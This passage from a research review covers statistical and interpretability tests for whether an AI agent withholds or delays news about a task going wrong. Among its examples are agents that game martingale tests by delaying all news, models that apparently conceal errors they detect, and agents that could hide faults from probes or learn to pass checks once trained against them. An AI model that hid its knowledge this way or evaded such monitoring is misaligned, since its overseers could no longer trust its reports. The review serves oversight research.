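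More generally, if f is any quantity the agent knows at step t, then f × (b_{t+1} − b_t) must average zero, so each choice of f gives the principal a different test.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the current belief itself. They fit the line

b_{t+1} − b_t = β0 + β1·b_t + error

to many changes of belief, and the slope β1 is the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope suggests overreaction, because beliefs that have moved too far tend to come back. The slope misses a constant drift, however. An agent whose confidence falls by 0.05 at every step has a slope of zero, so a principal should check that β0 is zero as well.

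Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it loses. They measure movement by the squared change in belief, and uncertainty by b(1 − b). Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty over one step is

(b_{t+1} − b_t)² − [b_t(1 − b_t) − b_{t+1}(1 − b_{t+1})] = (2b_t − 1)(b_t − b_{t+1}).

The agent already knows 2b_t − 1, so the right-hand side must average zero. Over a task that ends in a known outcome, average total movement must then equal the uncertainty at the start. An agent fails this test if it keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain, or if it becomes certain with too little movement.

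### Which silences these tests detect

In the ten-step task, the uncertainty at the start is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. The table applies the tests to four ways of reporting after step 3. All four agents start at 0.64, and the last change is from the final report to the outcome, which is 1 or 0.

| What the agent reports after step 3 | Average change at step 3 | Average change at the end | Average total movement |
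|---|---|---|---|
| Its true belief (0.25 or 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 0.9 in every case | +0.26 | −0.26 | 0.366 |
| 0.9 without the fault, 0.64 with it | +0.156 | −0.156 | 0.230 |
| 0.64 in every case | 0 | 0 | 0.230 |

The agent that says 0.9 despite the fault is easy to catch. Its tasks succeed only 64% of the time, so its confidence predictably drops by 0.26 on average. With about 14 tasks, the expected drop would be twice its standard error. A drop of 0.05 would need about 370 tasks to reach the same ratio.

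The agent that shares only good news passes the comparison of total movement, because its confidence moves too little at step 3 and too much at the end, and the two errors cancel exactly. But it fails if the principal checks each step separately. Its confidence tends to rise at step 3, and tasks it still rates at 0.64 after that step succeed only 25% of the time.

The agent that says 0.64 until the end passes every test, because its reports never change in a predictable direction and it is perfectly calibrated. An agent that withheld its news until step 9 and then told the truth would also pass. In both cases, the reports are the same as those of an honest agent that saw the evidence later or not at all. Statistical tests of this kind therefore can't detect when an agent delays good and bad news equally.

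The principal can catch such an agent only by using information that its reports leave out. She can let f be 1 if the agent's log shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.64 is followed by an average drop of 0.39 in runs with the fault and an average rise of 0.26 in runs without it. These changes cancel out across all runs. To use this test, she must know that the agent had already seen the fault, so she again needs something like t*.

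Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test also misses any movement that starts from a belief of exactly 0.5, because 2b_t − 1 is then zero. An agent that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass. Another test, which uses the previous change as f, can catch an agent that reports bad news gradually, for example as 0.64, 0.5, 0.4 and finally 0.25, because each fall predicts another.

A single task rarely provides enough evidence to show that an agent's reports were dishonest. For a belief that starts at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject honest updating with 95% confidence, but reaching that total takes about eight swings between 0.2 and 0.8. Very small movements can never be enough to reject it in a single task. The test also requires the agent to report probabilities. If the agent reports only an expected completion date, any sequence of dates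 could be rational unless the principal knows how uncertain the agent was about each one.

### Measured on people and language models

Failing a martingale test doesn't show dishonesty, because honest people fail too. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people and found about 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

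He and colleagues applied their score to six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A score of 0.1 means a belief 10 percentage points higher at the start of a step tends to rise by one point more during that step.

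Entrenched models also made worse forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than always predicting 50% would give, and a score of 0.04 went with a slightly worse one. The researchers didn't establish this link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. They also tested only how models reason from information they already have, not how they respond to new evidence.

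In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that did receive new evidence. Five newer models chose batches of experiments, saw the results and chose again. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to belong in the best combination.

The researchers found that errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. If the judge happens to overestimate a belief at one step, the next estimate will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. When random errors have variance σ² and true beliefs have variance V, a rational agent's measured slope is

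−σ² / (V + σ²).

If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.2 instead of zero. The same errors add 2σ², or 0.02, to the measured movement at each step. Over ten steps they add 0.2, almost as much as the total genuine movement in the ten-step task.

To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error is unrelated to the errors in the change:

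Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1}).

They checked the method on a simulated rational agent. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which wrongly indicated overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After correction, the real models still overreacted to new data in every set of experiments in this analysis. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

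He and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies are compatible because only one gave models new data. Random measurement error also pushes the slope down, so it would tend to hide entrenchment rather than create it. Neither study looked for withholding, but they show that a principal would have to allow for ordinary mistakes in updating before treating a failed test as a sign of concealment.

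### Reading the answer before the model states it

When the agent is an AI model, the principal can look for evidence that is missing from the agent's reports. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's answer while it is still reasoning, in *Reasoning Theater*.

1. A probe reads the model's activations up to that point and predicts its final answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately.
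3. Another language model reads the reasoning so far and decides whether it indicates a final answer.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level scientific reasoning. On the easier questions, probes and forced answers often revealed the final choice almost from the start, long before the written reasoning did. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

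The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the text monitor's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. A figure near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the activations. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the harder questions.

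Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as though it were undecided. Some of the hesitation did reflect uncertainty, though. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or reached a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers found no consistent order between such steps and changes in the probe's reading, so the steps don't reliably show when the model changed its mind.

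Forced answers are useful evidence about reporting because they show that the model could have given the answer at that point, but the model might have worked it out only when asked. Nobody had told these models to announce an answer as soon as they had one, so the gap between activations and text doesn't count as withholding.

### Early signs of failure

A principal usually wants to know whether the work will succeed, not which answer the model will choose. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be wrong. For a small Qwen model, a probe that read the activations after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier that used only the words of that step. The model's own confidence was nearly the same whether its solution was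 wrong (4.55 out of 5) or right (4.87).

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, but the evidence for concealment is weaker than the evidence for an early signal. Their text classifier relied on word frequencies, so a better classifier might have found more signs of error in the text. The probe may also have detected problem difficulty rather than errors, the same ambiguity that affected Hathidara's early forecasts. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The probe gave the wrong attempts higher error scores in several models, but the difference was small in a 14-billion-parameter model. In a reasoning model with only 14 usable problems, the difference was reversed but not statistically significant.

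In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), a probe predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The AUROC was lower within the easy problems alone (0.77) and within the hard ones (0.72), so differences in difficulty can account for some of the probe's overall accuracy. More than a third of the solutions also reached the study's 512-token limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would reach that limit.

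Yuan and colleagues then tried to use their signal to improve the model's answers.

- Pushing the activations away from the direction associated with errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- When they generated 12 attempts and kept the one with the lowest error score, the small model was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points.
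- Copying activations from a correct attempt into a new one lowered the small model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and mixing the two equally lowered it to zero.

They conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose a failure but not to repair it. If so, the model may be unable to act on the signal, and perhaps unable to report it. But the experiments tested only whether the model could solve more problems, not whether it could learn to give a warning.

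### Why a decodable answer is not yet a decision

A successful probe may not be detecting a settled belief. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe could detect that information even if the model later rejects the candidate.

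To separate the two, Han and colleagues chose moments just before a model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They used only runs that ended in the right answer, and trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. The results on a synthetic puzzle were as follows.

| Model | Next name: accuracy (chance) | Final answer: accuracy (chance) |
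|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

The probe could read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time 16 tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. At that last point the model was about to write the answer down, but a principal who saw only the 86% figure might conclude that it had already decided and was hiding the answer.

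The pattern reversed with a different model, set of questions and type of probe. On MMLU questions, a probe on Qwen3-8B beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option the model would mention. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had named any option, which fits the findings of Boppana and colleagues. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference caused the reversal, but some of their probes failed to train. They warn against treating a failed probe as evidence that the information is absent.

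In an exploratory experiment on the puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations before one name with those from before another. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The name it was about to write therefore seemed largely separate from what it would conclude, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

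A principal who probes for a fault faces the same problem. If a probe responds at step 3, it may only be detecting an error message in the agent's context. She should check that it doesn't respond to similar messages that turn out to be harmless, and that it separates successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Even if it passed both checks, it would show only that the information was present, not that the agent could have reported it or had decided not to.

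An agent's written reasoning can reveal its intentions more directly. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing it out and can better control what it shows.

### The risk of training against a test

Once a developer rewards an agent for passing a test, a pass becomes weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may have found another way to pass. Yang and colleagues warned of this when they built FaithDetector.

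If the developer penalises every step between t* and the report, an agent can avoid the penalty by reporting promptly, but also by handing over every difficult task before t* or by never making the observation that would complete the evidence. It might also learn to recognise planted faults. Rewarding successful recoveries from temporary faults would discourage premature handoffs, but it wouldn't make an agent look for faults it could ignore.

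He and colleagues suggest turning the Martingale Score into a training objective and checking whether the Brier score improves with it. That check is essential because an agent that never changes its report has no predictable changes, so training on the martingale property alone would reward the agent that always says 0.64. Scoring the confidence at every step against the outcome avoids this, because honest reports then score better than the constant one. A developer could therefore train on these per-step scores and keep the martingale tests for checking.

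Training against a probe is riskier. If a developer penalises an agent whenever a probe finds signs of an unreported fault, the agent could learn to avoid the penalty either by reporting the fault or by representing it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Yuan and colleagues propose training models to act on their internal error signals, but they haven't tested this.

A model's written reasoning can change even when its developer doesn't target it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the ability to monitor such reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

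A developer can reduce these risks by keeping some types of fault and some probes out of training. She can also fit a new probe to the model after training. If the new probe finds unreported faults that the old one no longer detects, the agent has learned to pass the test without reporting what it knows.
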